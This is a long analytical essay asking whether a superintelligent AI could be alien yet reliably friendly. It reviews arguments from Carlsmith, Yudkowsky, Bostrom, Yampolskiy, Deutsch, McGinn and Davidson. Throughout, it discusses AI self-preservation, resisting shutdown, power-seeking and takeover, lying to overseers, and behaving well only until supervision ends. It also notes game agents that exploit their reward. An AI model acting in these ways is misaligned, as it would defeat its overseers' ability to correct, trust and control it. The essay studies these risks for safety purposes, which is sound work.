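# Can a Superintelligent AI Be Both Alien and Reliably Friendly?

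## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but mathematicians, philosophers and AI developers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about how one would treat people. Part of that argument is about a machine whose thinking no human could follow.

Some people hope that such a machine could still keep ethical restraints. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends a guarded version of this hope in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He argues that an AI's motives need not resemble human motives, so long as they lead it to reject rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, in the situations it actually meets. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough for real use even though some doctored pictures fool them that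 would not fool a person. But he still considers it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down power over humans.

Others doubt that the hope makes sense at all. They think a sufficiently intelligent mind would be incomprehensible, and that nobody can count on the goodwill of a mind they do not understand.

### The doubt as an argument

Set out in steps, the doubt runs as follows:

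1. A mind that is intelligent enough is incomprehensible to humans.
2. Humans can neither build friendliness into an incomprehensible mind nor check whether it is there.
3. Unchecked motives, in a mind with that much power, would probably lead to disaster.

If all three premises hold, building an AI of that intelligence would probably be disastrous.

"Incomprehensible" here means beyond human understanding even with explanation and time. This is much stronger than "not yet understood", which already describes present-day AI. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) presents impossibility results to support premise 1, though they cover only some of a machine's decisions.

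Premise 2 draws on the fact that people understand one another partly because they have the same mental equipment. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an online essay, points out that humans have no such inside knowledge of a mind that runs on processes they lack. They seem to be left with familiarity with its behaviour. The essay allows a possible exception, which bears directly on ethical restraint. Law, negotiation, proof and other activities with their own norms might stay intelligible even when strange processes produce them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds a further worry in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares: a superintelligence would understand humans better than they understood it, so they could not contain it or make it safe.

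Some people hold premise 3 without relying on the other two. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In one pessimistic chain, which appears 14 times among 12 speakers, a capable AI pursues goals that leave no place for humans and displaces them. In another, which appears 6 times among 4 speakers, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit people who cannot contest its power. Neither chain requires the AI to be incomprehensible. A reader could therefore reject premise 1 and still expect a catastrophe, so refuting the doubt would leave much of the pessimism about AI unanswered.

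A stronger version of the doubt holds that incomprehensibility itself makes hostility likely. Ignorance and high stakes are enough to support the ordinary version, but the stronger one requires some reason why a mind that humans cannot follow would tend to turn against them. Writers do not always distinguish the two. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the researcher Bill Hibbard's warning that, because the thoughts of such machines are incomprehensible, humans could not sort out the effects of conflicts between the machines' interests and their own. His warning gives a reason to fear conflicts that nobody can trace, but no reason to think that incomprehensibility causes them.

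### Early history

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that machines would one day design better machines, and that the result could be utopia or human extermination. The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, then wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use, since machines would design those. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Good's claim that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had stopped short of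 the disturbing part, which was that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Its arrival would be a "singularity", a point at which existing models of the world fail. He judged confinement impractical because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would eventually talk his way out. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. Even so, Vinge described the outcome that optimists hope for, a universe "we never really understood, but filled with benevolent gods".

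Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, treated that outcome as a design problem. He defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, and explicitly left open what internal design would produce those actions. Copying human friendship instincts was only one option. *What is Friendly AI?*, a shorter piece on the same programme, rejects piling up safeguards against an unwilling machine. It argues that designers must create an AI that wants to be friendly, and that they have already failed if it stops wanting that. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, similarly proposed making friendliness a superintelligence's top goal. He argued that the superintelligence would keep this goal, because an agent that wants X will not rationally turn itself into one that wants Y if the change makes X less likely. The argument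 assumes a mind with a definite, explicit goal structure, a condition that later developments made important. Bostrom noted that humans may not have such a structure.

### What "alien" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from a single word. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate several uses of "alien" in writing about AI. With their distinctions and Bostrom's, at least five senses need keeping apart:

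- An AI may have abilities beyond human ones that people still recognise as abilities, such as proving theorems or planning.
- It may have an unfamiliar origin. Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, has this largely in view, together with a profile of strengths and weaknesses unlike any person's.
- It may have unfamiliar motives. Bostrom imagines one superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel, and another that wants only to make paperclips.
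- It may produce ideas that humans would probably never have had but can grasp and test once somebody states them.
- It may use concepts that humans cannot grasp, because no human concept adequately matches the distinction it draws.

A mind is incomprehensible in the sense premise 1 requires only if it has concepts that humans cannot grasp. The paperclip-maker's motive is very alien but easy to describe. So an AI could have strange drives, or outperform every living mathematician, and humans might still be able to understand what it wants.

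A missing word is weak evidence too. Russian has separate basic terms for lighter and darker blue where English has one, but English speakers can see the two shades. Pierucci and colleagues describe a more radical possibility, in which researchers find a pattern inside a model, measure when it is active and establish how it affects the model's behaviour, but still can't state what it represents. They treat whether trained models use such concepts as an empirical question.

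Carlsmith also cautions that a tangle of unfamiliar circuits does not make a mind alien in any way that matters for safety, since human behaviour comes out of a tangle too. What matters is whether the conduct of the whole system departs from acceptable human conduct in practice and in catastrophic ways.

### What "friendly" can mean

An AI could be friendly because it has the same goals as humans, or because it keeps certain restraints, meaning that it rejects some kinds of action whatever they would achieve. Carlsmith uses lying as an example of restraint. An agent that accepts a prohibition on lying rejects any action that involves a lie, even if honesty now will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. An agent with the goal of minimising lies would tell one lie now to prevent those five.

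This difference lies behind two designs that Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky's later writing. A sovereign AI has goals that people trust so completely that it may act without human correction; in Yudkowsky's phrase, it "wants exactly what we extrapolated-want", that is, what humans would want on fuller reflection. A corrigible AI has imperfect goals but still follows instructions and accepts correction and shutdown. (Yudkowsky sometimes uses "corrigible" more loosely, for any powerful AI whose values are not quite right and which somehow fails to kill everyone. Carlsmith observes that these are different properties: people resist being killed or brainwashed, and they are not at present trying to exterminate humanity.)

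The two designs tolerate very different amounts of error. Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing of value to humans. On that assumption, a sovereign AI must have exactly the right goals, and alien motives of any sort are close to fatal. It would also take over the world benevolently, which Carlsmith counts as going rogue. A corrigible AI can be mistaken about a great deal, provided it reliably refuses to escape human authority. Restraint is therefore a much better basis than shared goals for hoping that an alien superintelligence could be safe. According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigibility is the better near-term target, but they expect attempts at it to fail too.

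Being reliable also differs from being known to be reliable. Yudkowsky's 2001 description of perfect software listed the two separately: it never fails, and its designers can know that it never fails, for reasons they can explain to a layperson. He advised planning for the lack of such knowledge, assuming that an AI's thinking is opaque and that it could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried. Premise 2 treats building a friendly AI and checking that it is friendly as one task, but an AI could be friendly without anyone being able to confirm it, which would not help much in deciding whether to switch it on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* suggests that recognising such an inability to understand could itself be useful in making that kind of decision.

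The title contains three questions. The first is whether a mind can be both friendly and incomprehensible, which is mainly a matter for philosophical argument. The second is whether present methods would produce such a mind, which depends on how training works and what it has produced so far. The third is whether humans could know they had succeeded, which depends on the tools for checking and whether those tools have mathematical limits.

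### How developers make and study current systems

The leading AI systems of 2026 are built around language models. A language model uses a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of mostly human writing and repeatedly adjust the weights, after each large batch of predictions, to bring the predictions closer to the actual text. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed". Nobody writes in an explicit top goal of the kind that Bostrom's argument for lasting friendliness assumed. But Carlsmith sees an advantage in training on human writing, because a model has to learn early on what humans mean by "honesty" or "harmlessness". A model can know what honesty means without caring about it, but learning these concepts early makes them likelier to shape its motives. Natural selection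 could not shape human motives through the concept of genetic fitness in this way, because humans lacked that concept until recently.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the developers' software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some scores measure success at the task, and others, usually given by another AI, measure whether the behaviour fits a written specification or "constitution". Pierucci and colleagues describe two accounts of the result. According to the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed, pretraining teaches a model to enact many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On the "Shoggoth" view, the underlying model is an agent in its own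 right that playacts the assistant, and its goals might be alien or inscrutable. If the persona account is right, people can study an AI's motives in roughly human psychological terms, whereas on the Shoggoth view a friendly manner reveals little about the underlying agent's goals.

Chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. Developers can train a model on the results of its reasoning without rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself. Training then gives the model no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of the text, and a human or machine monitor can read the text for signs of trouble. This method doesn't cover anything the model computes without writing it down.

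Interpretability researchers try to read those unwritten computations. A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, and researchers look for patterns in these lists that correspond to concepts. In an early demonstration with lists for single words, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". Researchers later found a direction in the internal activity of chat models that corresponds to refusing a request. Removing it made the models refuse much less, and adding it made them refuse more. These results show that some human concepts have recognisable counterparts inside models. They are poor evidence that all of a model's concepts have human counterparts, because many of the methods start with a concept that a human has chosen and labelled, as Pierucci and colleagues stress. Carlsmith is more hopeful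 but concedes that the same evidence has serious selection effects.

Generalisation is how behaviour learned in training carries over to situations unlike those in training. A classifier that has learned to recognise cats from one collection of photographs generalises well if it also recognises them in new places and odd poses. Alignment is the work of getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge for alignment and says the field has no satisfactory theory of it. The challenge is more serious with superintelligence, because developers cannot safely rehearse a situation in which the AI really could overpower humanity. They can reward a model for declining power in a simulated test, but its restraint would have to carry over to the real situation the first time.

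## Arguments over whether a superior mind must be incomprehensible

Premise 1 of the doubt holds that a sufficiently intelligent mind is beyond human understanding. Yampolskiy, who argues for this premise, calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it. He claims that a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted domains would make some decisions of both kinds, while a program that only plays tic-tac-toe makes neither. His argument depends heavily on the requirement that accuracy and understanding be complete.

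### Yampolskiy's case

Yampolskiy begins with the example of a mortgage lender's neural network that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. The lender could report all hundred facts with their weights, but this accurate explanation would be useless to the applicant. It could instead name the two most important facts, but the other 98 also contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have been different. He concludes that explanations of complex decisions lose accuracy as they become easier to follow.

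The example shows that short explanations leave things out, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. "Your debts counted against you more than anything else" omits nearly all of the calculation, and the applicant can still act on it. To get from "incomplete" to "inaccurate", Yampolskiy has to assume that an explanation must carry every detail that affected the result. Hardly any explanation of human conduct would pass that test, and he accepts as much. He notes that people cannot say how they recognise faces, and that in split-brain experiments they made up reasons for what they had already done. He takes this to suggest that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. If so, it is no special feature of superior minds, and it has not stopped people from trusting one another with good reason. (They do have shared mental equipment to go on, which an AI would lack.)

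Yampolskiy then tries to generalise the point with a theorem about data compression. Any decision, together with the model and data behind it, can be written as a string of binary digits. There are 2^N strings of N digits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without losing information. Any given method can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten digits or more. Yampolskiy treats an explanation as a shortened description, so on his account some decisions will not have one. The arithmetic is sound, but it counts all possible strings, most of which have no pattern. A mind that models the world well does so by finding patterns, so its decisions are hardly a random sample of those strings. The theorem also applies only to compression that loses no information, whereas Yampolskiy says a useful explanation needs only the information relevant to the decision.

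He uses a similar counting argument to claim that a human mind, which has a limited number of possible states, can never fully understand a mind with many more. The same standard would imply that nobody understands the weather, which also has more possible states than a human mind.

Yampolskiy concedes that an AI could limit itself to decisions it knows it can explain, which matters for premise 1. He advises against such a limit because the AI would sometimes have to pass over the best decision, and that could also be unsafe. But an AI that gave up some performance to stay intelligible might still be far more capable than any human. Whether superior minds turn out to be incomprehensible would then depend partly on how much performance developers were willing to give up, and Vinge's worry about competition from less restricted rivals applies here too.

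Next, he treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Some proofs are too long to survey or too complex to grasp, and explanations of this kind can be too. He says that turning a neural network into a giant tree of "if" statements would make it readable but not understandable. He is right about some explanations, but he does not show that the problem extends to the decisions people most need to understand. A full proof of the queen sacrifice has to cover every possible reply, while a spectator may only need to hear that the king cannot get off the back rank. Likewise, somebody deciding whether to trust an AI's plan needs to know whether it involves disabling the AI's overseers, but does not need a proof that the plan is optimal.

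Yampolskiy's analogy with human ability is more intuitive. Students heading for the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate admission, while those heading for history average 148. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and an adult to be at least as hard to bridge as the gap between an adult and a small child, and he predicts that people will be unable to understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But the exam scores only show who tends to enrol in each field, so they don't establish what a history student could learn with a good teacher and ten years. The IQ figure is even weaker evidence, because IQ ranks people against other people and does not describe a kind of thought. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, a rank so rare that no human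 population is likely to include anyone who holds it.

The comparison with children is more useful. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from may be told that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother, or that a stork brings them. The first answer is simple and roughly true and the second is a lie, but the child can't tell which kind he has been given. Yampolskiy warns that an advanced AI could likewise tell believable lies suited to its audience's mental capacity. The obstacle here is the AI's possible dishonesty more than the limits of human intelligence, because an honest superintelligence could give people simple, roughly true explanations.

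His last comparison is with simple computing machines. A machine with a small fixed memory cannot check whether brackets balance if they may be nested to any depth, but one with more memory of the right kind can. People hold about seven items in short-term memory, while an AI might hold a trillion. He thinks that, for similar reasons, humans will in practice fail to understand some of an AI's explanations, though he grants that in theory, "given infinite time", humans and AIs belong to the same class of machine.

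He sums up by saying that if a superintelligence explained itself, we would not understand it. This adapts Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could speak. But a lion is no cleverer than a human, so superior intelligence cannot be the obstacle. Philosophers usually think the obstacle is how differently a lion lives from us. On that reading, the remark applies as much to stupid AIs as to brilliant ones, and gives no reason to think that AIs get harder to understand as they become more intelligent. Language models also differ from lions because they learned language from human writing.

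### Moves, reasons and concepts

Premise 1 gains some of its plausibility from three claims that people often conflate: that humans cannot predict what a superior mind will do, that they cannot follow its reasons, and that they cannot possess its concepts.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) gives a short proof that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the machine, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person. The proof rules out precise and consistent prediction by an unaided human. It does not rule out statistical forecasts, as Yampolskiy says, or forecasts of what the machine will not do. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that a program will never move a bishop straight ahead, without being able to play at its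 level. Calling an AI restrained is a prediction of this kind. However, programmers write the rules into a chess program, and a language model does not acquire its restraint that way. Yampolskiy also states that unpredictability is not the same as incomprehensibility. He concludes that unpredictability makes a 100% safe AI impossible but that a safer AI is still achievable.

People can often follow a move in a game that they could not have predicted, once a commentator explains it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a harder case. An eleventh-century householder would understand cooling a house with river water, but he would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because he would not know the facts that make it work. *Strong uncontainability*, a companion piece, suggests that for most real problems, the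 best solutions found using all of modern science would be ones that nobody in the tenth century could have verified.

These examples are about missing knowledge. Medieval people had the same kind of brain as people today, and the householder could have followed the sketch after a course in physics. The examples therefore don't show incomprehensibility in premise 1's sense, which has to remain even after explanation. They still matter for safety, because an AI's overseers may have to approve a plan before anyone has taught them enough to judge it. This kind of failure also doesn't extend to everything a superior mind does. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who has learned how to avoid losing can hold a superintelligence to a draw.

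That leaves the claim about concepts, which is the one premise 1 needs.

### Forecasting a stronger player

Yudkowsky argues that people who cannot predict a player's moves may still be able to predict the result. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, in which an observer becomes less sure of an agent's exact actions, and more sure of where they will lead, as the agent gets more intelligent. If the programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, had been able to predict its moves, they could have played as well as it did. They gave up that ability when they built a superhuman player, but they still knew that it would try to win.

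Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player whose rating exceeds an opponent's by *d* points has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players expect 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the power of ten is 10^(−1), or 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points it is 1/1.01, about 0.99, so the favourite should collect around 99 points from a hundred games. The formula has no term for the moves or the position. A person who barely knows the rules can use it, and the forecast becomes more confident as the gap widens, just when the favourite's moves get harder to guess.

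Arbital shows that this confidence cannot come from guesses about the moves themselves. Suppose an onlooker assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The onlooker's predictions for the next move are the same for both programs, but the expected results differ because only Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win. A move the onlooker thought unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably found a strength in the move that the onlooker missed.

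Predicting what a superior mind will achieve depends on knowing its goals. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky writes that he can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game "because I know, and understand, Kasparov's goals". Similarly, if a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know, he cannot predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive, provided that the friend wants to get him there, plans well and knows the roads. If the driver were instead a kidnapper who also knew the roads, the passenger would see much the same unfamiliar turns and be badly wrong about the destination. Elo ratings also assume that both players want to win. An 800-point favourite who had taken a bribe to lose would score close to 0.

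Everyone grants that a superintelligence would be competent. The dispute is over its goals, which Vingean reasoning takes as given. Greater intelligence would make people more confident of a good outcome if they knew the system was friendly, and of a bad one if they knew it was hostile, even if they could not follow a single step it took. Bostrom drew a similar connection between goals and outcomes in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes. He thought the values of whoever governed after superintelligence arrived would determine what the world looked like, so anyone who could work out those values could predict a good deal.

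Arbital suggests that an observer could infer an agent's goal by looking for a compact description of what its past actions have brought about, and expecting more of the same. This works well for a chess program but less well for an AI under supervision, because an AI that wanted good results and one that was waiting for the supervision to end would both produce them. Arbital adds that observers may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. Somebody who found a giant alien machine could recognise its pipes and superconducting cables as good engineering without knowing what the machine was for.

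### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans can understand any concept. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he reasons that all thinking is computation and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything an artificial mind can. In his view, the only limits are speed and memory, and technology can equalise both. He also draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses. If every thinking entity has to create explanations in fundamentally this way, people can understand an artificial one with concepts they already have, such as creativity, disobedience and morality.

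*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if human brains lack speed and memory, computers will make up for it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something else, then part of the world is inexplicable, which he considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

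Several participants in the discussion reply that a person can emulate a thought without understanding it. With unlimited paper and time, someone could work through an enormous calculation by rote and have no idea what it was about. One participant points out that a kindergarten child could learn to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without seeing how they relate to anything else. A human who emulated a superintelligence by hand would likewise be manipulating symbols without understanding what they meant.

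This is a serious objection to the argument from computation, but Deutsch does not rely on that argument alone. He treats the general ability to explain things as something beyond the ability to compute, and his "guess" is that every AI would have it. It is also hard to establish that humans have this ability without limit. As another participant observes, no human could think of something that humans cannot think of, so the lack of known exceptions is weak evidence.

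His argument also covers only minds that create explanations. Deutsch did not think the AI of 2019 did this, and his argument would not apply to a system that outperformed people in some other way. Even if he is right about minds that create explanations, they are not guaranteed to behave well. He says that an artificial mind's choices would be hard to predict, and that nobody could prove from its initial state what it would never think. He expects such minds to be "very dangerous—exactly as humans are", and he trusts in raising them as members of an open society with full rights. Someone who accepted all this would reject premise 1 but would still have no way to confirm in advance that an AI would restrain itself.

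### McGinn's closed minds

The philosopher Colin McGinn's work suggests a way out of Deutsch's dilemma. McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He thinks humans are closed to whatever natural property of the brain accounts for consciousness. On his view, the link between the brain and consciousness has a complete natural explanation, but human minds are the wrong kind to reach it. If this makes sense, Deutsch is wrong to assume that whatever is inexplicable to humans has no explanation.

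Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, dispute McGinn's thesis that human minds are closed to some answers, which he also applies to questions about free will and the self. Their main objection is that people may be unable to take in an answer psychologically and still be able to represent it. Quantum mechanics may be an example, since physicists calculate with it very successfully while many of them say that it makes no intuitive sense. If a superintelligence's concepts were like that, humans could state its claims and test them. Nobody can give a direct example of closure, because anyone who could spell out the concept would have grasped it. The evidence would have to be indirect, such as the patterns Pierucci and colleagues describe that can be measured but not stated.

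A mind is also closed only with respect to particular properties. A superintelligence might understand consciousness through concepts no human could grasp and still want something as easy to describe as paperclips. For premise 1 to support premise 2, those concepts would have to be part of the AI's motives, or of the parts of its plans that affect people. McGinn's argument gives no reason to expect they would be.

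### Davidson and the untranslatable mind

Deutsch and McGinn disagree about how far human understanding reaches, but the philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that the idea of a mind wholly beyond it makes sense. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1973) identifies a system of concepts with a language, or with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. An utterly alien system would then be a language we could not translate any significant part of. He argues that speaking a language requires finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, which we can hardly attribute to a speaker whose words we cannot translate. So the less we can translate, the less reason we have to think that anyone is speaking a language at all.

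Davidson argues that we can't reach an alien language by stages. If we could translate Saturnian but not Plutonian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, we would still have to know that they were translating, and our only evidence would be our own translation of what they told us. Defining an alien scheme as one that is largely true but untranslatable doesn't help either, because our best account of truth for a language pairs each of its sentences with a sentence of ours that states when it is true, and that pairing is a translation.

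He allows that translation can partly fail. A language may contain words with no equivalent in ours, and we can make sense of these gaps as long as we can translate the language around them. Translation succeeds only if we start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, which philosophers call charity. If a friend with good eyesight points to a ketch and calls it a yawl, another kind of sailing boat, we conclude that he uses the word differently, not that he has misjudged the position of the mast.

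Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson makes reality depend on what human minds can conceive. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel attacks roughly as the claim that if something exists, then someone with mental capacities much like ours could conceive that it exists. Nagel's counterexample is people with a permanent mental age of nine, who could never conceive of many things that would exist even if they were the only people in the world. We may be in the same position relative to something greater. Davidson could answer that his conclusion concerns what we could be in a position to judge, and that he expressly keeps the notion of objective truth. But that answer concedes the point that matters for safety, which is that a wholly alien mind might exist even if we could never recognise it as a mind, and it could rearrange the world whether or not anyone credited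 it with beliefs.

Davidson's argument is more reassuring about the AI that people are building. Language models use human languages, and people easily translate most of what they produce, so a wholesale failure of translation is unlikely. If a few of an AI's concepts matched none of ours but a great many others did, translation would fail only in part, and Davidson thought people could make sense of partial failure. But his method takes the sentences a speaker holds true as its evidence, so a skilled liar can defeat it. The method also requires shared beliefs but not shared goals, and two chess opponents can agree about nearly everything on the board while wanting opposite results.

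### Understanding in time to act

The dispute over premise 1 depends partly on how much time human understanding may take. Yampolskiy grants that the difference between humans and superintelligent machines is practical and that infinite time would remove it in theory. This brings him closer to Deutsch, who says that speed and memory are the only limits. Yampolskiy's comparison with simple machines doesn't establish premise 1 if "beyond human understanding even with explanation and time" means unlimited time. The premise is far more plausible if the limit is a human lifetime, or the hours before somebody has to approve a plan, and it then no longer requires concepts that humans could never grasp. For example, Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than the jailer, who would need about 114 years to work through one hour of the prisoner's thought.

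Deutsch answers that the technology that speeds up artificial thought will also speed up human thought. An interviewer on the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that nobody can expand the memory and speed of a human brain as easily as those of an AI. The interviewer also doubted that everyone can explain what the cleverest people can, since between 21% and 24% of Americans score in the lowest band of a national literacy survey, where people struggle to find the expiry date on a driving licence. Those scores may reflect poor schooling as much as any limit on the brain. The objection about expansion is harder to answer, because Deutsch's argument requires human minds to be faster by the time they face a superintelligence, and AI developers are not waiting for that. The upgrade also might not help people who haven't had it. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's views accepts that he might come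 to understand anything if engineers gradually extended his brain, but adds that his future self could not explain it to him as he is now.

Overseers do not need to follow all of the AI's thinking in real time. They can make it wait before it does anything irreversible, and they can study it for months before they switch it on. What they learn protects them only if the AI's motives stay the same once its actions have real consequences.

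## Arguments over whether alien motives would be hostile

People who cannot follow an AI's plans have to rely on its motives. Current methods might produce a superintelligence whose motives are very unlike human ones. Some writers think this difference alone would make it deadly, even if it hated no one.

### Malice and indifference

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) locates the danger in indifference and points to how humans have treated less intelligent species. A farmer may drain a marsh because he wants the land, without any ill will toward the frogs. The paper rejects the picture, common in science fiction, of hostile machines with human vices such as resentment or a lust for power, because nobody has a good reason to expect human traits to appear spontaneously in a machine. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, also describes Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-maker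 as indifferent. It would use people as raw material because it values paperclips, not out of "any actual malice".

*The Singularity Controversy* also uses "indifference" to describe a well-meaning AI that does not know what people value most. Such an AI might conclude that humans would be best off permanently on hallucinogenic drugs. The word poorly describes an AI that is trying to help, but the danger is real, because an AI can care about people and still be wrong about what is good for them.

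Neither danger requires an incomprehensible mind, so neither supports the stronger claim that incomprehensibility itself makes hostility likely. Pessimists rely instead on claims about goals, known as orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the fragility of value.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. Dung explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that intelligence here means the ability to attain goals, whatever they are. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, not how likely they are. It also allows for a superintelligence devoted to human welfare, so on its own it supports optimism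 as much as pessimism.

Dung finds some support for the thesis in reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, even one as simple as the points in a video game. Some game-playing systems have become skilful at something pointless, collecting points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence, and he is unsure how far the evidence extends to other kinds of training. That uncertainty matters for language models, which acquire much of their ability by predicting human text before any reinforcement learning begins.

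Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. An AI that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to make paperclips can both use more computers, electricity and money. Both will also achieve less if somebody switches them off or gives them a different goal. Bostrom's list of such means includes self-preservation and "goal-content integrity", or keeping one's final goals unchanged. In a passage Petersen quotes, Bostrom suggests that keeping its goals would matter more to software than surviving. A program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy, as long as some successor pursues the same goal.

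Convergence could bring an indifferent AI into conflict with people, who have resources it could use and may try to stop it from taking them. *On Controllability of AI* quotes a warning that a superintelligence could acquire resources so effectively that humans had almost none left. But the incentive to gain power depends on the AI's goal. An AI that wants only to finish translating a letter by noon would gain little by seizing a power station, and trying to do so could make it fail at the translation. The incentive is greatest for an agent that cares about the distant future, can always achieve more of what it wants, and expects a grab for power to succeed.

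### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky argues that giving an AI nearly the right goals would not be enough, because human value has several components and losing just one could ruin the future. Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples in an essay on human and AI values. If the goals left out boredom, the future might consist of one ideal experience repeated forever. If they left out contact with reality, everyone might end up in a machine that simulates a happy life. If they left out consciousness, the universe might be full of flourishing creatures that felt nothing.

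The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument is an extreme version of Goodhart's law, the observation that an indicator becomes unreliable when somebody optimises for it. Let U be what humans value and V the AI's slightly different goal. Among familiar options, U and V rise and fall together, so an AI that pursues V also produces plenty of U. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger set of options and picks x*, the one with the highest V. If U and V are unrelated across that larger set, learning that x* has the highest V tells us nothing about how much U it has, and so

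E[U(x*)] ≈ the average of U over all the options.

Most possible arrangements of matter are worth nothing to humans, so the expected result is close to nothing.

The conclusion depends on U and V differing greatly in unfamiliar cases. If they never differed by more than a small ε, x* would fall short of the best possible U by at most 2ε, however hard the AI optimised. A "slightly wrong" goal could therefore mean one that is slightly wrong everywhere, which does little damage, or one that is right in familiar cases and badly wrong elsewhere, which could be disastrous. Training can only show that a goal is right in the cases the training covers. Carlsmith says that the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the correlation breaks down. He also cites an objection by the AI researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples are very particular kinds of small difference, because each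 deletes a value altogether, whereas an AI might have all the human values in slightly wrong proportions.

Carlsmith then asks why the argument wouldn't also apply to other people. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with replaying a perfect experience or living in a simulation, so by Yudkowsky's standard a universe they optimised would be worthless. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track across San Francisco and then end in different cities. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but with unlimited power they might build universes that horrified each other. Carlsmith still thinks a great many humans would do far better than paperclip-makers. His comparison suggests that part of the danger comes from giving any single agent unlimited power, whether or not its values are alien.

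Yudkowsky expects an AI's abilities to improve in new situations while its values go astray, because an AI can correct a false belief when its predictions fail. Goals that suited its training but are terrible elsewhere don't make its predictions fail, so it has no similar signal that they need correcting. Carlsmith observes that humans who reflect on their values also lack such a signal, if there are no objective moral facts to guide them.

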